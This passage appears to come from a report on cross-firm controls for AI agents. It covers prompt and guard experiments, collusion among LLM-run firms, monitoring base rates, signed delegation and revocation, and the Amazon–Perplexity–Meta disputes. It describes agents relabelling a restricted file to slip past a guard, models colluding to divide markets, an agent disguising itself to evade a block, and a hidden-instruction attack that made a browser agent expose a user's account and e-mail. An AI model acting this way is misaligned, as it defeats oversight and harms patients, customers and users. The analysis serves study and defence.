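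| Provenance prompt | The detailed rule and the file's original permission | Nothing | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard reading local state | Notice that a guard checks the permission currently shown on the file | The guard | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard reading original authority | Notice that a guard checks the file's origin, and that ordinary changes keep the restriction | The guard | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

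Without a rule, the payoffs raised the violation rate as intended, from zero at the lowest pressure level to 20.8 per cent at the highest.

### A guard that relied on the label

All 22 violations under the guard reading local state came from the 96 episodes in which an ordinary change could alter the permission shown on the file. Agent A relabelled the file, the new label showed the transfer as allowed, and the guard let the file go to Beta. The guard worked as designed, but it checked a record that the agent could change. The guard reading original authority checked the restriction that Alpha had first placed on the file, and treated it as lifted only after an approval or an authorised sanitisation. It let no violations through in the same 96 episodes.

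The 22 failures measure how often models used this weakness when nobody had told them to look for one. DeepSeek V3.2 used it in 18 of its 24 episodes and Mistral Small 4 used it in four, while the other two models never did. The failures don't indicate how many real guards have the weakness, because Abdullah X deliberately built it into the scenarios.

A gateway in the claims chain that checked only labels would have the same weakness, because it would let through an unlabelled summary of a restricted file.

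The guards also differed in what happened after a refusal. The guard reading original authority blocked at least one attempt in 51 episodes. Agent A then completed the task within the rule in 44 of them (86.3 per cent) and did not complete it in the other seven. The guard reading local state blocked an attempt in 32 episodes. Agent A recovered safely in 22 of these (68.8 per cent), but in eight the refusal only delayed the transfer and Agent A later broke the rule.

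The detailed prompt and the better guard both resulted in zero violations, but Agent A never attempted a forbidden transfer under the prompt, while the guard blocked the attempts it made. Those attempts would succeed if the guard went down for a day, and if someone deleted the detailed prompt, no other control would stop forbidden transfers.

### Why the scores do not rank prompts against guards

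The detailed prompt matched the best guard and clearly beat the weaker one, which counts against the common assumption that a rule in code is always stronger than a rule in words. But the experiment doesn't establish that prompts are better than guards in general. The detailed prompt stated that relabelling leaves a restriction in force. The weaker guard failed on this point, and the prompt that accompanied it didn't mention it. Abdullah X therefore considers each treatment a package of information and enforcement, and doesn't attribute the difference to either one.

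The detailed prompt's zero violations also did not quite hold in a separate test, which used three equivalent phrasings of each task. The violation rate there was 25.0 per cent with no rule, 10.1 per cent with the guard reading local state, 1.7 per cent with the detailed prompt and zero with the guard reading original authority. Oddly, the provenance prompt led to seven violations even though it gave Agent A more information than the detailed prompt, so a firm can't assume that a longer prompt is safer.

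Larger models still committed violations under the weaker guard, which reads local state. In the scenarios with the most conflict, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had an overall violation rate of 40.3 per cent of episodes with no rule and 13.9 per cent with that guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone reached 25 per cent with the guard. There were no violations with either the detailed prompt or the better guard.

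POLIS is a preprint that used small, artificial tasks and, in its main study, mostly small models. Only Agent A ran on a language model, and an episode ended once it had handed the task to a capable specialist, so no two AI agents interacted. Agent A also belonged to the organisation that owned the file, whereas in the claims chain the agent most likely to break the record rule belongs to the processor. Zero violations in 384 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent.

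The most serious limitation is probably that Agent A chose from a short list of actions. Agents that write free text can disclose something in half a sentence without taking a forbidden action. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mireshghallah and others in which models summarising meetings leaked private information in roughly 40 per cent of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts. They also cite evidence that models get worse at withholding information as a conversation gets longer. A processor whose agent writes summaries should expect results closer to these than to the zero in POLIS.

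### What controls inside one firm do well

Even so, there is a good case for starting with the application layer. The processor can add a paragraph to its agent's prompt the same day, without asking the hospital or the insurer, and if the paragraph works, the agent attempts fewer actions that a shared gateway would have to block. The processor's own checks can also use the content of the file and the purpose of the task, which are not available to a gateway that reads only labels.

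Some of these controls don't depend on the model following its instructions. Reid and colleagues describe agents that handle only placeholders, such as a tag in place of a date of birth, while a separate program inserts the real values that a given recipient is allowed to receive. The agent can't put the date of birth in a summary because it never had it. Reid and colleagues also recommend having agents fill in fixed forms instead of writing free text, because a program can check a form for missing or unexpected entries.

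Early checks also matter for ordinary mistakes. Barrak studied a chain of agents that planned, executed and reviewed work, and found that a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If the hospital's agent attaches the wrong patient's scan, the hospital is in the best position to notice.

Another experiment in POLIS suggests that prompts can affect how much of a shared resource agents request. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and a program limited each request to 30 units. Abdullah X compared agents that didn't know the limit with agents that did, and counted how often those needing less than 30 units asked for exactly 30. When agents knew the limit, the count rose from 0 to 7 of 256 requests among those told to maximise their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 among those told to maximise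 everyone's welfare. A short instruction to request only what the task needed brought both figures to zero.

The effect is small, but it matters for the rate rule. If each firm tells its agents that they may make 100 registry calls an hour, some agents may treat that number as a target. A shared counter can block the 301st call, but it can't detect unnecessary calls among the first 300. A sentence in each firm's prompts can reduce those unnecessary calls.

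Prompts can lead to worse outcomes in ways that violation counts don't measure. In the main POLIS study, the average outcome value was 6.24 under the detailed prompt, 6.78 under the better guard and 7.51 with no rule. The detailed prompt told Agent A to use a compliant internal route if one was available, which probably kept it from asking for approval when approval would have led to a higher value. Abdullah X treats these averages as secondary because they include penalties that the researcher chose.

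### A written ban among competing firms

Agent A lost at most one point out of ten by obeying the rule in POLIS. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested written rules in a setting where breaking them was more profitable. They simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much of each product to make and a product's price falls as its total output rises. Two firms sell the same two products over repeated rounds, and a language model runs each firm with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The firms can't exchange messages, but they can see past prices and market shares. If each firm gradually leaves one product to the other, both end up with a near-monopoly.

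The researchers compared three conditions. With no rule, the firms competed freely. With a written ban, each firm's prompt prohibited coordination, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that someone might be monitoring its decisions. With enforced rules, a conventional program used public market data to compute how specialised the firms were and how concentrated each product's market was. When these figures crossed fixed thresholds, another program issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. The rulebook was public, and each firm received a notice every round of its status and how to recover it.

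The reasoning behind the fines is a simple inequality:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S is the firm's expected loss if it does. If collusion brings an extra $200 and the chance of a sanction is one in four, S has to be at least $800. The inequality counts only one round's gain, so a detector that takes ten rounds to react would require heavier sanctions.

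Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 simulations per condition with six pairings of models and scored each simulation from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean score, two firms using Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
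| Mean score, two firms using GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The written ban had little effect on average. It seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast, but firms using GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the ban than without it. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings.

These rules worked more by repeated correction than by prevention. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs received at least one sanction. Nearly a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion. The detector and the final score were based on the same two quantities, specialisation and concentration, and the notices advised firms to make both products. The experiment therefore shows that firms changed the behaviour they were fined for, but it is less clear that customers would have paid less. Total profit fell by 16 per cent compared with no rule, but the fines may account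 for part of that.

A written rule therefore worked very well in POLIS and hardly at all in the market. The most likely explanation is that the rules were of different kinds. In POLIS, an agent could recognise a forbidden transfer as a single action, and getting approval was an almost equally good alternative. In the market, collusion is a pattern of decisions about quantities rather than any single decision, and a firm that avoids it gives up profit that its prompt tells it to pursue. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so this remains a hypothesis. If it's right, a prompt is a reasonable first control for the record rule but a weak one for the rate rule, at least when a firm has a backlog to clear.

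### What a partner can check

Even if the processor adopts the detailed prompt from POLIS, and its agent obeys it as well as the agents in the experiment did, the hospital can't confirm that the prompt is there. A post by the market-research firm Forrester, *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, describes the same problem for companies that buy agents from vendors. The vendor describes what the agent can do and makes claims about how it will behave, but the buyer doesn't control the prompts or the vendor's tests and can't verify compliance independently.

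A prompt in place during an audit may also be gone a week later. An engineer at the processor might shorten it to save money, or remove a sentence that makes the agent refuse too many legitimate claims. Even an unchanged prompt can lose its effect during a long task, because agents follow earlier instructions less closely as the text they are working with grows.

The processor may also switch to another model, and the hospital may never hear about it. This matters because a prompt's test results are specific to the model it was tested with. In the experiments, under the same guard and in the same 24 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never used the changed label, while DeepSeek V3.2 used it 18 times. The same ban coincided with less collusion for Grok-4 Fast but more for GPT-5 Mini.

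Even the better guard in POLIS, if run on the processor's servers, would give the hospital no more assurance than the prompt, because the processor could switch the guard off unnoticed.

### What one firm's monitor misses

A monitor that only detects violations is still useful, because a firm that learns of one can at least stop the next. But separate monitors can miss a violation that appears only when several agents' actions are added together. In Forrester's example, a company allows one message per customer per day, but five agents for different product lines each contact the same customer once that day.

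*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in a company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups. A separate team monitors each group, and nobody compares the results. Separate firms would also need an agreement to share data before they could make such a comparison.

Collusion is the clearest case. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) analyses a form in which each firm's bids, viewed alone, are indistinguishable from those of a competitive bidder. Collecting more bids from any one firm wouldn't help an auditor, because the evidence lies in how the firms' bids relate to one another. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a study of pricing agents built on language models, concludes that reading the agents' written reasoning isn't enough either. It recommends also running statistical tests on market prices, for example to detect prices that stay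 above the competitive level. These tests need data from the whole market and may reveal that something is wrong without identifying the agent responsible.

Market data have revealed such patterns before. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others. It found that in markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit means of communication and didn't use language models.

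### What pooled monitoring adds

A pooled monitor combines data from several participants. Reid and colleagues propose one for federated settings that would require each participant to supply its own monitoring data. To detect collusion, it would look for synchronised price changes, bids that reinforce each other, and related shifts in supply or demand among firms that are supposed to be independent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the records such a monitor would need: the messages between agents, their actions, and what they read from and write to memory.

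Pooling also helps detect errors and malicious instructions that spread from one firm to the next, because each firm may notice only a small oddity. In the claims chain, the processor's agent might start to misread one procedure code. The hospital would receive a few more queries than usual and the insurer would see a few strange claims, but neither would have much reason to investigate. Someone with both sets of records would notice that all the odd cases involved the same code and passed through the processor on the same day. A review of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading it. Sixty were duplicate posts from one source, which an organisation couldn't have known if its agent had read only one of them.

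Some experimental evidence supports the benefit. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups related activity from different user accounts and has a language model review a group only once enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic, it caught misuse spread over many accounts about 30 per cent earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The experiment also assumed that one company could see every account's conversations, whereas the three firms would first have to agree to share theirs.

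### Ten violations in a million messages

The volume of harmless traffic is a problem for any monitor that looks for rare events. Suppose the agents in the claims chain exchange 1,000,000 messages a day, and 10 of them break the record rule. A monitor detects 95 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless messages. On an average day, it catches 9.5 violations and raises 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real is

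9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,050. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms take about 334 hours, which is the work of 42 people. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under such a load begin to approve things by reflex, and then the 9 or 10 real violations may pass even though the monitor flagged them.

Catching more violations would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 would still raise 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

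Published tests often allow more false alarms than this example does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts and measured how much misuse each caught while flagging at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts. They note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. Estimating how such a monitor would perform in service therefore requires redoing the calculation with a realistic proportion of misuse. If the monitor flagged 10 per cent of harmless transcripts, a million of them would produce 100,000 false alarms.

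A second monitor can reduce the number of alarms people have to review. If it had the same accuracy as the first, checked the 10,000 alarms and made unrelated mistakes, about 100 false alarms and 9 real ones would remain, which two people could review in a morning. But monitors built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If the second monitor repeated only half of the false alarms, 5,000 false alarms would remain.

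An alarm also has to come in time, since nobody can recall a file once the insurer has it. Pramod and colleagues therefore credited a monitor only if its first alarm came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harm. When the harmful instruction came from outside material the agent had read, this interval was typically two messages long. When a user had spread a harmful task over many requests, the interval was longer, but every monitor was poor at placing its alarm within it. For instructions from outside, monitors that judged the agent's actions did far better than monitors that judged the content of the conversation, which did about as well as chance. For the record rule, the best place for an alarm is just before the file leaves, and the system has to hold the file until someone or something has dealt with the alarm.

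Base rates are a problem only when monitoring requires judgement. The registry can count its calls exactly, so an alarm at the 301st call in an hour is never false.

### The privacy cost of pooling

A pooled monitor needs data that the firms may have good reasons, or legal duties, to keep separate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting loss of control over AI from the outside, describes the general difficulty that cloud and model providers hold the most informative data but have no mandate to investigate it. The independent monitors who have that mandate lack the data. The paper suggests voluntary sharing, modelled on the groups in which financial firms exchange signs of fraud. Members would share indicators of unusual activity but keep the underlying records to themselves.

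How far this works in the claims chain depends on the rule.

| What each firm shares | What a pooled monitor could detect | What the monitor's operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of registry calls | More than 300 calls in an hour | Each firm's workload |
| File number, restriction mark, approval and destination | A marked file that reaches the insurer without approval or de-identification | Which files moved and when |
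| Full messages | Passages from a restricted file in an unmarked summary | Patients' records and the firms' internal business |

Enforcing the rate rule takes away almost no privacy. Detecting the hardest violations of the record rule requires reading the full messages, so the hospital would have to show patients' records to one more organisation to find out whether the insurer had received them. False alarms would reduce privacy further. At 10,000 a day, reviewers would open thousands of harmless messages about patients to find 9 or 10 violations.

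The firms could instead search the messages on their own systems and share only the alarms. This keeps the records where they are, but the hospital would depend on the processor to run the search properly and report what it finds.

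## Identifying agents, passing on authority and withdrawing it

When the processor's agent sends the insurer a request, the insurer's system has to decide within moments whether to act on it. The insurer's list of accounts doesn't help much, because the agent belongs to another firm and may be acting for a clerk at a third firm. Under the stop rule, the insurer must also know whether the request depends on authority that the hospital has withdrawn. The request therefore has to include evidence of where its authority came from.

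### What the insurer needs to know

The insurer needs four facts about the request:

- **Which agent sent it.** This means the particular running copy. If the processor runs 20 copies of the same agent and one goes wrong, the insurer should be able to refuse that copy and keep serving the others.
- **Which organisation answers for the agent.** Someone has to correct mistakes and pay for them.
- **Whose authority the agent is using.** The processor's agent has no right of its own to a hospital's files.
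- **What limits apply.** These include the permitted actions, the files they cover and the time at which the authority ends.

According to The Cipher Brief, a security framework from the AI company Anthropic recommends giving each copy of an agent a unique cryptographic identifier. The identifier should appear in the copy's access requests and in logs, and stay the same for as long as the copy exists.

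Such identifiers use digital signatures. An agent holds a private key and its owner publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. This helps the insurer only if it knows whose public key it has. The three firms can exchange their own keys when they sign the agreement, and each can then vouch for its agents' keys.

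Many agents instead use a person's login. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine calls this the default failure, because the receiving system then can't distinguish what the person did from what the agent decided. The login also gives the agent all the person's permissions, however small the task.

### A chain from a clerk to the insurer

Delegation means passing on limited authority. Suppose a hospital clerk wants the hospital's agent to get a batch of claims paid. The clerk may read files 1 to 200, send them out for claims, and approve the disclosure of restricted files. The clerk gives the agent the rights to read and send but keeps the right to approve. The agent then hands part of the work to the processor's agent. Each delegation leaves a signed record.

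| Step | Signed by | Given to | What it allows | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delegation | The hospital's identity system, for the clerk | The hospital's agent | Read files 1–200 and have claims submitted from them | 17:00 |
| Second delegation | The hospital's agent | The processor's agent | Submit claims from files 1–40 | 12:00 |
| Request | The processor's agent | The insurer | Submit the claim from file 17 | Used once |

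The insurer receives all three records together and works through them:

1. It checks the first delegation with the hospital's public key. That delegation contains the public key of the hospital's agent.
2. It uses the agent's key to check the second delegation, which contains the public key of the processor's agent.
3. It uses that key to check the request itself. A thief who copied both delegations couldn't use them without the private key of the processor's agent.
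4. It compares the limits at each step, and confirms that nothing has expired and that nobody has revoked an agent in the chain.

The comparison of limits keeps authority from growing. If A₀ is the clerk's own authority, A₁ the first delegation and A₂ the second, the rule is

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀.

No delegation may cover more than the one before it. The hospital's identity system must check that A₁ lies within A₀, because the insurer doesn't know what the clerk may do. The insurer can check the later delegations itself. If the hospital's agent wrote "files 1–300" into the second delegation, its signature would be valid, but the insurer would refuse a claim from file 250 because the first delegation stops at 200. Likewise, the earliest expiry time in the chain applies.

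All this depends on the insurer checking every delegation in the chain. If it checked only the last one, the hospital's agent could pass on authority it never had.

The limits must also be written in terms that a program can compare. A program can check that files 1–40 fall within files 1–200, but it can't reliably determine whether "urgent cases" falls within "routine claims work". The firms therefore need a common vocabulary for permissions, as they did for the assume-guarantee proof.

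Narrowing, which stops each delegation from exceeding the one before it, also doesn't enforce a limit on the total. If the hospital's agent may make 100 registry calls an hour, it can delegate 100 calls an hour to each of five other agents, which can then make 500 between them. As under the rate rule, the limit must be split among the agents or enforced with a shared count.

### What people have built so far

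The mechanisms that could carry such a chain cover different amounts of it. OAuth, a standard used across the web, lets a server issue a program with an access token, a credential that permits certain operations without the user sharing a password. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who logged in. Organisations already use both standards to give each other's employees access to their systems. Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, can also record that one party is acting for another and list earlier actors. But under its specification, the earlier actors are for information only and must not be used in access decisions. Token Exchange can therefore give the insurer a history of the delegation, but it does not require the insurer to compare the limits at each step.

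The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, concluded in its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) that existing standards are adequate for agents inside one organisation, but that delegation across organisations and from agent to agent is unsolved. A draft extension, OIDC-A, would add information about the agent and its delegation chain to OpenID Connect. According to Infosecurity Magazine, no protocol of this kind for agents has been adopted.

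South, Marro and colleagues proposed a fuller design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and sets the limits. The service receiving the request checks all three together. South and colleagues also suggest translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions that a person can review, which would help with limits such as "routine claims work". Their design remains a research proposal.

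Signed web requests cover less but are further developed. In Web Bot Auth, a scheme that the network company Cloudflare has promoted, an automated visitor signs parts of each request, including the name of the site and an expiry time. It also gives an address where its operator publishes the public keys. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, uses these keys to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. The site can learn from the signature who operates the agent, but not which user sent it or what that user allowed.

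Payment companies have concentrated on the user's consent. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025), a mandate is a signed record of what the user agreed to buy. When the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the basket, and the user signs to approve them. When the user is absent, the agent relies on a mandate the user signed earlier, which sets limits such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The merchant and the payment companies can check these records and use them later if the user disputes the purchase. The hospital's approval of one restricted file could take the same form, naming the file and its recipient.

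In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (2025), agents sign their web requests. The signature shows the merchant whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the merchant checks it against keys in a directory that Visa runs. In Agent Pay, Mastercard registers the agent and issues a token that replaces the card number and ties the payment to that agent.

| Mechanism | What someone signs | Who verifies it | Adoption |
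|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | The user's login and the program's permissions | The service that receives the request | Universal for people; agent extensions are drafts |
| South and colleagues' design | The identities of user and agent, and a delegation linking them | The service that receives the request | Research proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | Parts of each web request | The website or its traffic filter | In use by some agent operators, including OpenAI |
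| Agent Payments Protocol | The basket, or the user's limits for a later purchase | The merchant and payment companies | Announced by Google with more than 60 organisations |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request to browse or pay | The merchant, using Visa's directory | Introduced in October 2025 |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A payment token tied to a registered agent | The card network and the card issuer | Launched market by market; Australia in January 2026 |

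The adoption of the payment schemes is hard to judge, because a list of supporters gives little indication of how many shops accept a mandate. But the schemes have an advantage over a new identity scheme, because card networks already have contracts with banks and merchants that settle who may join and who bears a loss. The claims chain's agreement could settle the same questions on a small scale.

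The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a US government centre that shows companies how to apply security standards, published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software agents in February 2026 and took comments until April. The paper proposes a project, and the centre's finished projects usually result in a practice guide with a working example built from commercial products. Infosecurity Magazine's article, written after Amazon blocked Meta's agent in September 2026, still refers only to the concept paper. The three firms therefore don't yet have an official reference design that they could require each other to follow.

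### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Amazon has had two disputes with companies whose shopping agents accessed its store without an identity scheme that both sides accepted. One, with Perplexity, concerns Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a user's account and place orders.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave Amazon's version of events. He wrote that Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent there, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused a request to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. Kaba argued that Amazon can't monitor or restrict agents it can't recognise. He also cited reports that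 attackers could make Comet steal its users' data.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity responded publicly that large corporations were using legal threats to block innovation and make life worse for people (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising. Perplexity said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

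The charge that Comet posed as Chrome concerns the User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, explains that websites often withhold features from browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy text from the headers of established ones. Chrome's own header contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for this reason. The post argues that a browser should serve its user, even where the website's operator would prefer a different experience. These points explain why a new browser would imitate Chrome, but they are a weaker defence of refusing to identify the agent after Amazon had asked.

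The courts disagreed about whose permission mattered. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes both rulings. In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon's store. It found that Amazon would probably win under the federal anti-hacking law because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whether or not the users had. In August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool.

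That decision depended on how the agent's traffic reached Amazon. Comet took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions. The user's computer then contacted Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never did so directly. Cooley points out that a company might still be liable if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the store directly. Stockopedia reported that one judge during the appeal instead compared the arrangement to a user giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

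The appeals court kept its ruling narrow, saying it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon relied on those terms when it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. When it launched Muse, Meta said that passwords and payment details are kept in secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper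 out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves anything Muse sends online. These safeguards may be good, but they are Meta's own application-layer controls, and Amazon cannot confirm from Muse's requests that they are running.

Both disputes had developed further by the end of 2026. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims against Perplexity but let those about its assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Meanwhile, Amazon and Meta were negotiating over Muse's access to Amazon's online store. *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store* (UA.News), which relays a Fortune report based on unnamed sources, names search results and advertising as the main issues. Amazon earns $68.6 billion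 a year from advertising, and an agent could let shoppers bypass the adverts.

Of the four facts the insurer needs, Amazon knew only whose account the agent was using. It had to work out from traffic patterns which agent had arrived and which company was behind it, and it had no record of what the customer had allowed. Amazon's terms now require agents to include identifying text in their requests. Infosecurity Magazine compares this to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door, because any program can send any text.

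A signature would make such a claim hard to forge, but it wouldn't have ended either dispute. An agent that identifies itself to Amazon is easier to block, so its maker has a reason to keep it anonymous unless Amazon first agrees to admit it. The parties also disagree about whether the customer or the store decides which agents may be used, and about the advertising money. In the claims chain, the firms have agreed in advance which agents to admit, so each firm gains from having its agents recognised.

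### How long withdrawn authority keeps working

The delegations in the example have a serious weakness because the signature shows only that someone once granted the authority, and the insurer can't tell from it whether they have since withdrawn it. If the hospital revokes its agent at 10:00, the delegation to the processor's agent still appears valid until 12:00. At two requests a second, the processor's agent could send 14,400 requests in that time.

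The simplest remedy is a short life. The hospital can require each request to carry a credential that expires soon after issue, and stop renewing it when it revokes the agent. In the worst case, the agent has renewed its credential just before the revocation. The number of requests it can still make is then its request rate multiplied by the credential's lifetime:

- 2 per second × 900 seconds = 1,800 requests with a 15-minute credential
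- 2 per second × 60 seconds = 120 requests with a 60-second credential

The stop rule allows 60 seconds, so it tolerates the first 120 requests. With the 15-minute credential, the other 1,680 break it.

A 60-second credential leaves no margin for error under the rule. If the insurer's clock is five seconds slow, it accepts the credential for 65 seconds after issue, and the last 10 requests breach the rule. The overrun can be much longer with ordinary software, because the specification for JSON Web Tokens, a common credential format, lets recipients allow a few minutes of leeway for clock differences. With two minutes of leeway, a 60-second credential lasts three minutes, which allows 360 requests, 240 of them in breach.

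Waiting time counts too, because the rule forbids acting on a request, not just accepting it. A request might pass the check 55 seconds after the revocation and then wait 20 seconds in a queue. The insurer can check it again just before acting, but some delay always remains. The firms therefore need a time budget:

L + r + e + q ≤ 60 seconds

Here L is the credential's lifetime, r is the time the hospital's system takes to stop issuing new credentials, e is the largest clock error, including any leeway, and q is the longest wait between the last check and the action. If r is 5 seconds, e is 5 and q is 10, the credential can last at most 40 seconds. The agent then has to renew it 90 times an hour, compared with four times an hour for a 15-minute credential.

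Alternatively, the insurer can ask the hospital before every action whether the authority still stands. The budget then no longer includes the lifetime, only the moment between the answer and the action. At two requests a second, each agent needs 7,200 checks an hour. An 80-millisecond check would use about a sixth of the half second between requests, which a claims system can probably tolerate.

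The greater drawback of live checks is that the insurer depends on the hospital. A status service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and an agent working around the clock would send about 5,200 requests in that time. If the insurer acts on those requests unchecked instead of refusing them, it no longer enforces the stop rule during an outage, so an attacker could benefit by causing one. Live checks would also show the hospital when the insurer acts on each claim.

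As a compromise, the hospital could send its partners a signed list of revoked agents every 15 seconds, even if the list hasn't changed. The insurer would act on requests that rely on the hospital's authority only if its latest list were less than 40 seconds old, so it would stop acting on them if new lists stopped arriving. This takes 240 messages an hour for each partner, however many agents the hospital has, and the system can lose one message without stopping.

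| Method | Requests the insurer may still act on after a revocation | Messages an hour | If the hospital's service is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute credential | 1,800, plus clock error and waiting | 4 per agent | Work continues for up to 15 minutes |
| 60-second credential | 120, plus clock error and waiting | 60 per agent | Work stops within about a minute |
| 40-second credential | At most 120 with the delays above | 90 per agent | Work stops within about 40 seconds |
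| Check before every action | Only those that have just passed the check | 7,200 per agent | Work stops at once, or continues unchecked |
| Signed list every 15 seconds | At most 120 with the delays above | 240 per partner | Work stops within about 40 seconds |

The signed list seems to suit the claims chain best, because a claim can wait a minute and the hospital doesn't have to answer thousands of queries. Checking every action makes more sense in a system that moves money irreversibly. The firms could also use the signed list by default and live checks only for restricted files.

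Whatever the method, the insurer must apply the revocation to the whole chain of delegation. If the hospital's revocation list contains only the hospital's agent, the insurer won't find the processor's agent there, even though that agent got its authority from the revoked one. The insurer therefore has to look up every agent named in the delegations, and the processor must publish a similar list for its own agents.

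### A known agent can still do harm

Identity controls establish who sent a request and on whose authority, but not whether the request is sensible. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, another browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a page on the discussion site Reddit. Hidden instructions on the page led the agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and e-mail. If Comet had signed its requests, every signature would have been valid, because the right agent was acting for the right user.

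Delegation limits reduce the damage in such a case. An agent authorised only to summarise one page couldn't have opened the e-mail if the mail service had enforced that limit. In the claims chain, hidden instructions in a patient's file could make the processor's agent submit false claims from files 1 to 40, but not from file 41. Within those 40 files, the insurer would have no reason to doubt the agent's credentials.

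A signature doesn't prove what software the agent runs, since the processor could replace the model and keep the key. Evidence about the software requires attestation. An agent's identifier gives investigators a common name to look for when they combine the firms' logs, and it lets the insurer block one faulty agent without cutting off the whole processor. The block fails if the processor can register the same agent under a new name, so the insurer also needs to hold the processor responsible for every agent it registers.

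## Keeping restrictions attached to data as it moves

The insurer can tell from the signatures on a claim which agent sent it and on whose authority, but not where the text came from. If the processor's agent has copied two paragraphs from a restricted file, the claim breaks the record rule even if every delegation is valid. Enforcing this rule requires provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since.

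Investigators usually read such a record after something has gone wrong, but a system can also check it before allowing an action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recent defences that allow or block an agent's action based partly on where the data in it came from. These defences build on information-flow control, a branch of computer security that Denning formalised mathematically in 1976. Its basic method, often called taint tracking, labels data at the source and passes the label on to everything derived from that data.

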